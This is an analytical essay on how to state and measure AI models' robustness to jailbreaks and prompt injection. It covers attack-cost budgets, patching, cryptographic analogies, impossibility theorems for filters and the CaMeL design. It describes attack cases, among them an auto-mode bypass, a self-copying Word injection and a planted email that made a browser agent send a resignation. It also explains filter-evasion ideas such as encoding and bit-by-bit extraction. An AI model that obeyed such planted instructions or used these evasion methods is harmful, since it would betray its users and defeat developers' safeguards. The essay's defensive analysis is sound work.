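Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks by return on investment. On this view, a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs the attacker less than it earns, and a success rate alone does not show that cost. They conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

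Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar strategy. Anthropic considers perfect protection against jailbreaks impossible for now. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or make universal ones extremely costly, and it monitors use of the model to catch those that succeed. For this monitoring, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says does real harm to its relationship with customers.

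Suppose one harmful answer is worth $500 to a fraudster. A jailbreak that costs $50 is worth buying, but one that costs $10,000 is worth buying only if the fraudster can use it more than 20 times. Price deters attackers less when they aren't looking for profit. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks.

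*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* gives another reason for explicit limits: vague tests let researchers mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. It also proposes simpler goals. People disagree about whether an answer is harmful, but a program can easily check whether it contains a slur. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only in response to a secret input. Since that input is known to exist, failing to extract the key would mean that the search had failed. Testers could then compare how much effort different searches need, without needing a judge to assess the model's answers.

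The paper also gives the main argument against this proposal. Commercial models run behind filters and account monitoring, and people have found simple rewordings that automated attacks missed. Effort measured on the hidden-key task would be good evidence about the attack program, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot whose attackers have different goals and different methods of attack.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak and the cost of using it

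The fraudster's calculation changes completely if the jailbreak is reusable. Let D be the cost of finding it, u the cost of using it once, and n the number of uses. The average cost per use is then

D/n + u

If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to develop (D) and $1 per use (u), a single use costs $10,001, but the average over 1,000 uses is $11. Anyone who copies the jailbreak from a website pays only the $1. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a "recipe", and stating what the first attacker spent on it doesn't tell readers what it will cost everyone else.

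Jailbreaks made for one model can also work on later ones. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* claims that eleven techniques from its existing catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of release. 0DIN sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. But if even one of the eleven worked as claimed, an attacker with access to the catalogue didn't need to spend any of their budget discovering a jailbreak for that model.

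This objection is right about claims that give a single figure. Giving two budgets, one for discovering a jailbreak and one for each use, would fix the problem. AISI's test of GPT-5.3-Codex came close by separately reporting the hours of development and the tries allowed per request. CNAS proposes a separate measure of "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. Diffusion is low when only one expert team can do so and high when the exact prompt is public.

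A robustness claim may need more than one figure even for the effort of discovering a jailbreak, because the relevant figure depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

### How much fast patching helps

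Developers can't make a known jailbreak expensive to copy, but they can limit the number of uses by blocking it quickly. Suppose the $10,000 jailbreak gets 50 uses a day. If the developer blocks it after two days, the average cost is $101 per use. If blocking it takes 100 days, the average falls to $3.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a filter on its input. In their most successful defence, they had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each kind of jailbreak and retrained the filter on them. After one observed example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6 per cent for variants the filter hadn't seen. Refusals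 of harmless requests rose only slightly.

The remaining few per cent still matter if an attacker can retry. If a variant worked 60 per cent of the time before the fix, a 93.6 per cent reduction leaves a success rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is about a third.

The experiment also assumed that the developer can detect successful jailbreaks after they happen. A jailbreak that nobody notices or reports gives the developer no example to use in retraining the filter. Peng and colleagues also chose the unseen variants themselves, so the results don't show how well the retrained filter would work against an attacker who studied it and adapted.

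Evidence from real products is mixed. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running log on his website, includes a case in which researchers recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and the same attacks stopped working after they reported it. In another case, a researcher found that hidden instructions could copy themselves from one Microsoft Word document to another through the AI assistant. Microsoft had 144 days before publication but still had no fix for the whole class of attack. Willison logs cases that interest him, so they don't show what is typical, but the Word case does show that reporting an attack early doesn't guarantee a quick fix.

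Developers may also fail to act on reports. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong approach because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Without such figures, readers have to guess n for a developer that relies on fast patching.

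### When 99 per cent is a failing grade

Willison doesn't think a defence is good enough just because beating it takes a lot of effort. After OpenAI launched a web browser with a built-in AI agent, its security chief wrote that adversaries would spend "significant time and resources" on prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, replied that this was why he didn't trust filters and similar safeguards. In application security, he wrote, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find any way through, however obscure. His earlier *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* had made the same complaint about products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks.

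Two different filters can both score 99 per cent in a test that picks attack methods at random. One stops each try with a probability of 99 per cent, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through. The other always stops 99 out of 100 methods but never stops the hundredth, so an attacker who discovers that method will get through on every later try. Willison's objection is strongest against the second filter, because the attacker has to find the gap only once.

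Against the first filter, the objection depends on the attacker being able to keep trying. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try gets the account banned. One account then succeeds before it is banned with probability

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

In the earlier example of account bans, where p was 1 per cent and d was 5 per cent, each account had a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before it was banned, so an attacker needs four accounts for a better than even chance. If the developer detects half of all failed tries, the chance per account falls to 2 per cent and the attacker needs 35 accounts. The filter is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from detection. How much better detection deters attackers depends on the price of an account.

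Detection stops repeated attempts only if the developer can see them and connect them to one attacker. The developer can't see attempts on an open-weight model that someone runs privately. Detection may also fail against prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of an assistant and then plant the finished text where other people's assistants will read it. The developer could still notice the same text in many users' sessions. Willison welcomes this kind of monitoring because it should leave new attacks only a short time to work. But it comes too late for the first victims, so the developer can't rely on it when one successful attack could empty a bank account.

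The value of a defence also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action. In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. That rate clearly fails Willison's standard, yet he agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He would rather restrict what the agent can reach, so that a successful attack does little damage.

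### Whose budget the claim describes

Even when a robustness claim states a precise budget, it may hold only for the attacks the evaluator tried. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, and none of the company's 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If these were independent draws from all possible attacks, the success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Less than a month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time.

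The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Rehberger's attack got the agent to run malicious code by exploiting the files around the agent. As a reader pointed out to Willison, it didn't make the model obey a planted instruction, so it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. But that distinction matters little to a user whose computer has been taken over. The 720 attempts tested one family of attacks, and more attempts from that family would not have included Rehberger's.

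Supporters of budgets can reply that a complete claim names the attackers' methods and skills as well as their spending, which lets outsiders try something else. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* doubted that many would, because re-testing language models takes so much computation and labour. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences later the same year, but a developer can't assume that somebody will check its claims before criminals do.

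Developers may also choose the unit or budget that makes their model look best. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version against an attack that rewrites the request after each refusal. The original was more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones, so a developer could truthfully report either model as the better one by choosing the budget.

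An average over subjects can also mislead. With template attacks, safety training raised the computation needed to reach a 50 per cent success rate overall. But for cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons, attackers got more successes per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. A developer that published only the overall figure would hide a decline in robustness in some of the subjects that matter most.

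Training a defence on the attacks used to test it is harder to detect. Miah and colleagues trained their defence on conversations from five of the seven attacks they later used to test it, though with different harmful requests. The 122-fold increase in cost came from one of these five. For the two attacks left out of the training, the increases were 3.1-fold and 6.5-fold. They reported those two separately, so readers can see the gap. An average over all seven would have been about 24-fold, mostly because of the attack with the 122-fold increase.

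Publishing the whole robustness curve makes it harder for a developer to stop at a convenient budget, and an outside tester who keeps some attacks secret makes it harder to train a model specifically for the test. Neither helps if the developer chooses the tester and publishes only the good results.

### Where the sides agree

Nobody in this dispute claims that current models can withstand an attacker with unlimited means. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that even OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution for its browser. Willison accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder. A claim based on testing should therefore always state a budget, and usually several, covering the discovery of attacks, their use and the attackers' skills. A certificate still needs a limit on the permitted change, but not on the attacker's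 effort.

The sides disagree about whether making attacks expensive is enough protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues' reasoning would support using a model whenever an attack would cost more than the attacker could gain. Willison advises against any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, no matter how many attempted attacks have failed.

Some observations could change their minds. Willison has predicted a disaster involving the security of coding agents in 2026, and says he would dearly like to be proved wrong. His position would look too strict if skilled outsiders repeatedly failed to break auto mode and a long period of heavy use passed without a serious incident. The case for budgets would look weaker if real attackers broke models with a high stated cost as quickly as models with a low one. Testing this would require recording how long independent attackers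 take to break each model after its release, and comparing that order with the published costs. The agreement between FAR.AI's and F5's rankings can't settle this, because both rankings came from the testers' own attacks, not from what criminals spent.

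## Can robustness be permanent?

A robustness claim that states the attacker's budget can still go out of date. It can also fail to cover the attack that somebody actually uses, as when Rehberger got past Claude Code's auto mode without what is usually called prompt injection. Robustness is therefore relative to a budget, a date, and a specification of what counts as an attack. Researchers in older branches of security have looked for exceptions to all three, and cryptographers found a form of security that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget.

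### A cipher that no budget can break

The key of a one-time pad is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender adds each key letter to the matching letter of the message, and the receiver subtracts it. Someone who intercepts the letters XQKRT can find a key that turns them into HELLO, another that turns them into LATER, and one for every other five-letter message. All of these keys are equally likely, so the intercepted letters are no evidence for one message over another. Even an attacker with unlimited computation therefore does no better than someone who guesses without seeing the letters. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949.

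The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. In the 1940s, Soviet suppliers printed some pages of key more than once, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. Shannon's theorem was still true, but it didn't apply to a cipher with reused keys.

The proof also covers only secrecy. Someone who knows that an encrypted order contains "pay 100" can alter it to make it decrypt to "pay 900" without the key.

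A claim that the one-time pad is secure therefore doesn't need a budget or a date, because its security has been proven mathematically. Randomised smoothing gives image classifiers the same sort of guarantee, apart from sampling error. But every robustness claim still seems to need a specification of the attacks it covers. For example, a program that answers "no" to every message withstands any text, but an attacker who gets into the machine can replace the program, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an attack.

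### Ratings in keys, minutes and points

Keys as long as the message are impractical for most uses, so ordinary ciphers use a short key many times and rely on there being too many possible keys for an attacker to try. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. In a public contest in 1997, volunteers who pooled their computers found a DES key in 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for $250,000.

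The 1998 machine tested about 90 billion DES keys a second, so a complete search would have taken about nine days. DES had the same number of keys as in 1977, but testing each one had become far cheaper. A rating in dollars or days therefore needs a date from the start, while a rating based on the number of keys an attacker must try stays correct until somebody finds a way to avoid trying them all.

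Burglary-resistant safes are rated in minutes. Under the American standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a TL-15 safe has to hold out for 15 minutes against testers with hand tools, drills and other portable tools. A TL-30 safe has to last 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and cutting wheels. For a TRTL-30 safe, they may use a cutting torch as well. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe.

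A safe's rating is useful because its owner can compare it with how long guards take to answer an alarm. If they arrive in ten minutes, a safe that resists for 15 may be enough. Similarly, seven hours of resistance to jailbreaking means little by itself if the developer never notices the attempts.

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators give an attack points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the product, the access needed, and the equipment. In the standard's general table, up to a day of work scores 0 and more than six months scores 19. Needing an expert adds 6 points, while public knowledge, unlimited access and ordinary equipment add none. An attacker with only "basic" potential can carry out attacks that total less than 10.

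By this table, the universal jailbreak that took AISI's expert more than seven hours would score 6, if the expert used only public information and ordinary equipment. A product with such a weakness would fall short of even the standard's lowest level of resistance. The improvement from ten minutes to seven hours would earn no points for time, because both fall within the first day. The table suits products that take months to break, and few AI safeguards have been shown to last that long.

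### Concrete security and the missing assumption

Cryptographers have a more exact way to state resistance. In concrete security, a system is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who takes at most t steps succeeds with probability at most ε. (This ε is a probability, not the distance used for images.) In the notation for vulnerability at a budget,

V(t) ≤ ε

Like a certificate, this is an upper bound, but it limits the attacker's effort instead of the size of a change.

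For a cipher with a k-bit key, an attacker who can only test keys one by one has a t/2^k chance of finding the key within t tests. The DES machine could test a quarter of all keys in 56 hours, so it had a one in four chance of finding the key in that time. Against a 128-bit key, a million such machines running for a century would have less than a one in a trillion chance. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none to the defender's.

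These figures assume that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher. Cryptographers instead show that breaking a system would require solving a well-studied problem, such as factoring enormous numbers, and assume that the problem is hard. A large enough quantum computer would factor such numbers quickly, so even these bounds hold at most until someone builds one. But many systems can rely on the same assumption, which thousands of people have tested.

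AI models have no such assumption behind them. Nobody has shown that jailbreaking a chatbot would require solving a problem that mathematicians already believe is hard. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) notes that only concrete assumptions, which claim a property for a particular object, affect practical use. A developer could make the concrete assumption that one particular chatbot resists every attacker who spends less than a million dollars. But the only reason to believe it would be that earlier attackers had failed, and the assumption was supposed to improve on that evidence.

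An attacker also often gets more feedback when searching for an attack on a language model than when searching for a DES key. A DES key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to nonsense, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close. With a language model, the attacker can often tell a near miss from a refusal and build on it. This may partly explain why a defender's extra computation raises the attacker's much less for AI models than for ciphers. In Howe and colleagues' spam tests, the attacker's computation rose by a smaller proportion than the defender's.

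Some researchers have tried to base robustness on an assumption that some task is too hard for the attacker. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) bases the security of a classifier on the difficulty of attacking a simpler, randomised classifier that the attacker can't query. That difficulty is unproven, but the paper argues that it is easier to test than the security of the full classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that limits on an attacker's computation can make a classifier more robust, but only after altering the learning task. It remained an open question whether this works for natural tasks, such as recognising images.

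Altering the task matters. For example, if every camera digitally signed its pictures, software could reject any picture altered afterward, because forging a signature is a hard problem. But signatures wouldn't stop an attacker from putting a sticker on a real stop sign, since that changes the scene before the camera signs the picture.

Computational hardness can also keep a defender from finding a robust model. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) constructs a classification task that has a highly robust classifier, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can find that classifier or any other with useful robustness. The task is artificial, so the result doesn't show that image recognition has the same problem.

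### What the impossibility results assume

Several theorems go further and state that certain defences can never be complete. Each depends on premises that matter as much as the conclusion.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Before any prompt, the bad component has a small weight α. A sentence typical of bad behaviour makes the bad component more likely, and the theorem assumes that each such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. A prompt that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's then exists, with a length in sentences of

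(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5.2 sentences if α is about two in a billion, and 7.2 if training makes the bad component 22,000 times rarer. The model almost never misbehaves by itself, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by adding two sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would add only another 1.4 sentences. These values of α and β fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models and traits such as agreeableness.

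The theorem doesn't establish how much effort an attacker needs to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues took the text for their experiments from a copy of Llama that they had trained to behave badly, and an attacker may have no such copy of a commercial model. The traits they tested were attitudes, which a model can express in any sentence. A model that never learned to make a weapon may have no component that gives correct instructions, in which case the theorem's premise fails. The theorem also doesn't cover filters or account bans, and Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

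*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) is about filters. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't reliably judge all the code that a model reads or writes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit and still catch a lot of malware.

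Their other main result applies to real systems with limited memory. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter sees only the answer. The sentence "the roses are doing well" could then stand for anything. If the filter has to block forbidden content even when it is encoded, it must block every sentence or none. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's request, because the request describes the code.

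Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user could, in principle, extract a forbidden answer one bit at a time from a model with only two permitted replies. At eight bits per letter, a 1,000-letter answer would take 8,000 requests, each giving a developer who monitors accounts a chance to notice the attack. Other attackers might combine a few harmless answers into something harmful, which takes far fewer requests but requires knowing how the pieces fit together.

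*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that someone could build a model that solves a time-lock puzzle hidden in a prompt and carries out the harmful request inside. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and extra computers don't help because the steps have to be done one after another. A filter that runs for much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

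The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. It covers a specially built model, which Ball and colleagues call "contrived", and doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots can be fooled. The proof also wouldn't apply if a developer let the filter run as long as the model, though this might double the computation needed for every answer. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker using a cryptographic key.

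Output filters have a similar limit. For some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model. These theorems, by Ball and colleagues, support the claim that no filtering method works for every possible model. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone. To the objection that such models are contrived, they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real attacks, such as a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016.

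The later paper *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, and similar prompts always get similar rewrites, it must let through at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts also stay unsafe after rewriting. A wrapper that refuses suspicious prompts breaks the second premise, because it can treat two nearly identical prompts completely differently. This proof, too, gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through.

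### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

None of these theorems rules out a system that gets its security from limiting actions instead of judging text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one called CaMeL, which assumes that some prompt injections will succeed and restricts what can happen when they do.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads outside material, such as emails and web pages, but can't use tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan.

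Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to their accountant. The plan is to find the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the email. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and the plan contains no step that deletes files.

An attacker might still change a value the plan uses. If the plan takes the accountant's address from a recent email, planted text could supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call, and could refuse to send an invoice to an address that came from an email.

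With CaMeL, V(b) is zero at every budget for the outcome "the assistant uses a tool that the plan doesn't contain", as long as the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is genuine. This makes CaMeL an exception to budget-dependent robustness, because trying a million wordings gives an attacker no better chance than trying one. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as attackers invent better wordings.

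CaMeL makes an assistant less useful and requires more computation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended assistant, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

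Stricter checks can make an assistant much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect, because they have to react to whatever appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant. A fake cookie notice and a subtly altered image could still misdirect it, even with an additional defence that raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended level.

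### What the design leaves out

CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions, so an attacker can still corrupt information. If a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, a planted review can make the summary wrong without any forbidden use of a tool. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it does nothing to stop a user who wants help with a weapon. If an attacker tricks the user into pasting malicious text into a request, the system treats that text as the user's own.

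Value tracking can have gaps too. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a public note only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, CaMeL doesn't mark the unchanged note as secret, although anyone who reads it can infer that the balance is high.

Another leak arises because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. One such fact is seldom serious, but an attacker who can cause repeated runs may learn the whole secret. For example, 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values. Protection against this leak therefore depends on the number of attempts, which the design was meant to make irrelevant.

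Garby and colleagues built their own system to close such gaps. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret or untrusted data can't influence the results it should be kept away from, except by affecting whether a program finishes or where the program explicitly allows an exception. On the banking tasks, their assistant was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The two failures don't contradict the proof if the policy permitted the actions involved, because the proof shows only that the software enforces its policy, not that the policy is a good one.

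Independent attackers have also tested these designs less than they have tested filters. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the published results come from fixed sets of attacks, the method that made many earlier defences look strong. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that restricts which tools an assistant may use and how. Progent had reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack reached only 2.6 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one small model with one handwritten style of attack, and they say the result doesn't establish that such systems are harder to beat.

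### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that prompt injection may never go away. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams that target people. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do, and aims to make attacks steadily more expensive. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

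In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, who works on platform security there, doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by defining the command before adding the user's text. Language models have no such division between commands and other text. David C writes that a model only predicts the next token, whether the preceding text came from its user or from an attacker.

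This is consistent with the case for CaMeL, which David C cites as an early example of designing for security. Rather than teaching a model to tell instructions from data, CaMeL keeps the data away from the model that plans, and uses ordinary software to limit the damage when the model that reads the data treats it as instructions. David C recommends restrictions of this kind, and says a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

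The disagreement is more about what a product has to do. An assistant that pays invoices can follow a plan fixed in advance, but a browser agent often can't know its next step until it has read a web page. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", which is more plausible for a browser agent than for an assistant that pays invoices. Opinion had not obviously shifted by June 2026, when a researcher from the software-security group OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

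### How ratings age

Where no guarantee exists, a rating slowly loses its value as attacks get cheaper. If the cost of an attack starts at C and halves every h years, after t years it is

C × 2^(−t/h)

For example, if a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find today and the cost halves every year, it will cost $1,250 in three years. A developer whose safeguards must keep the cost above $5,000 should withdraw the robustness rating after one year, when the cost falls to that level.

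Other losses are sudden, as when somebody publishes a jailbreak that others can copy, and a halving time cannot predict them. Severity ratings have the further problem that they change whenever another company releases a more capable model.

DES lasted 21 years before a machine could find a DES key within days. Anthropic's test of auto mode was less than a month old when Rehberger published his attack. Common Criteria certificates now normally expire after five years, which would be far too long for most AI safeguards. A rating for an AI model could instead expire after a few months, or sooner if the developer changes the system or someone publishes a better attack.

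Guarantees that come from a system's design don't weaken as attacks improve, but they can lapse when the design changes. An assistant with no means of paying people will still be unable to pay an attacker in ten years, however good attacks have become. If the developer later gives it access to a bank account, that guarantee no longer holds. A claim about such a system should list the tools it can use, so that readers can tell when the claim no longer applies.
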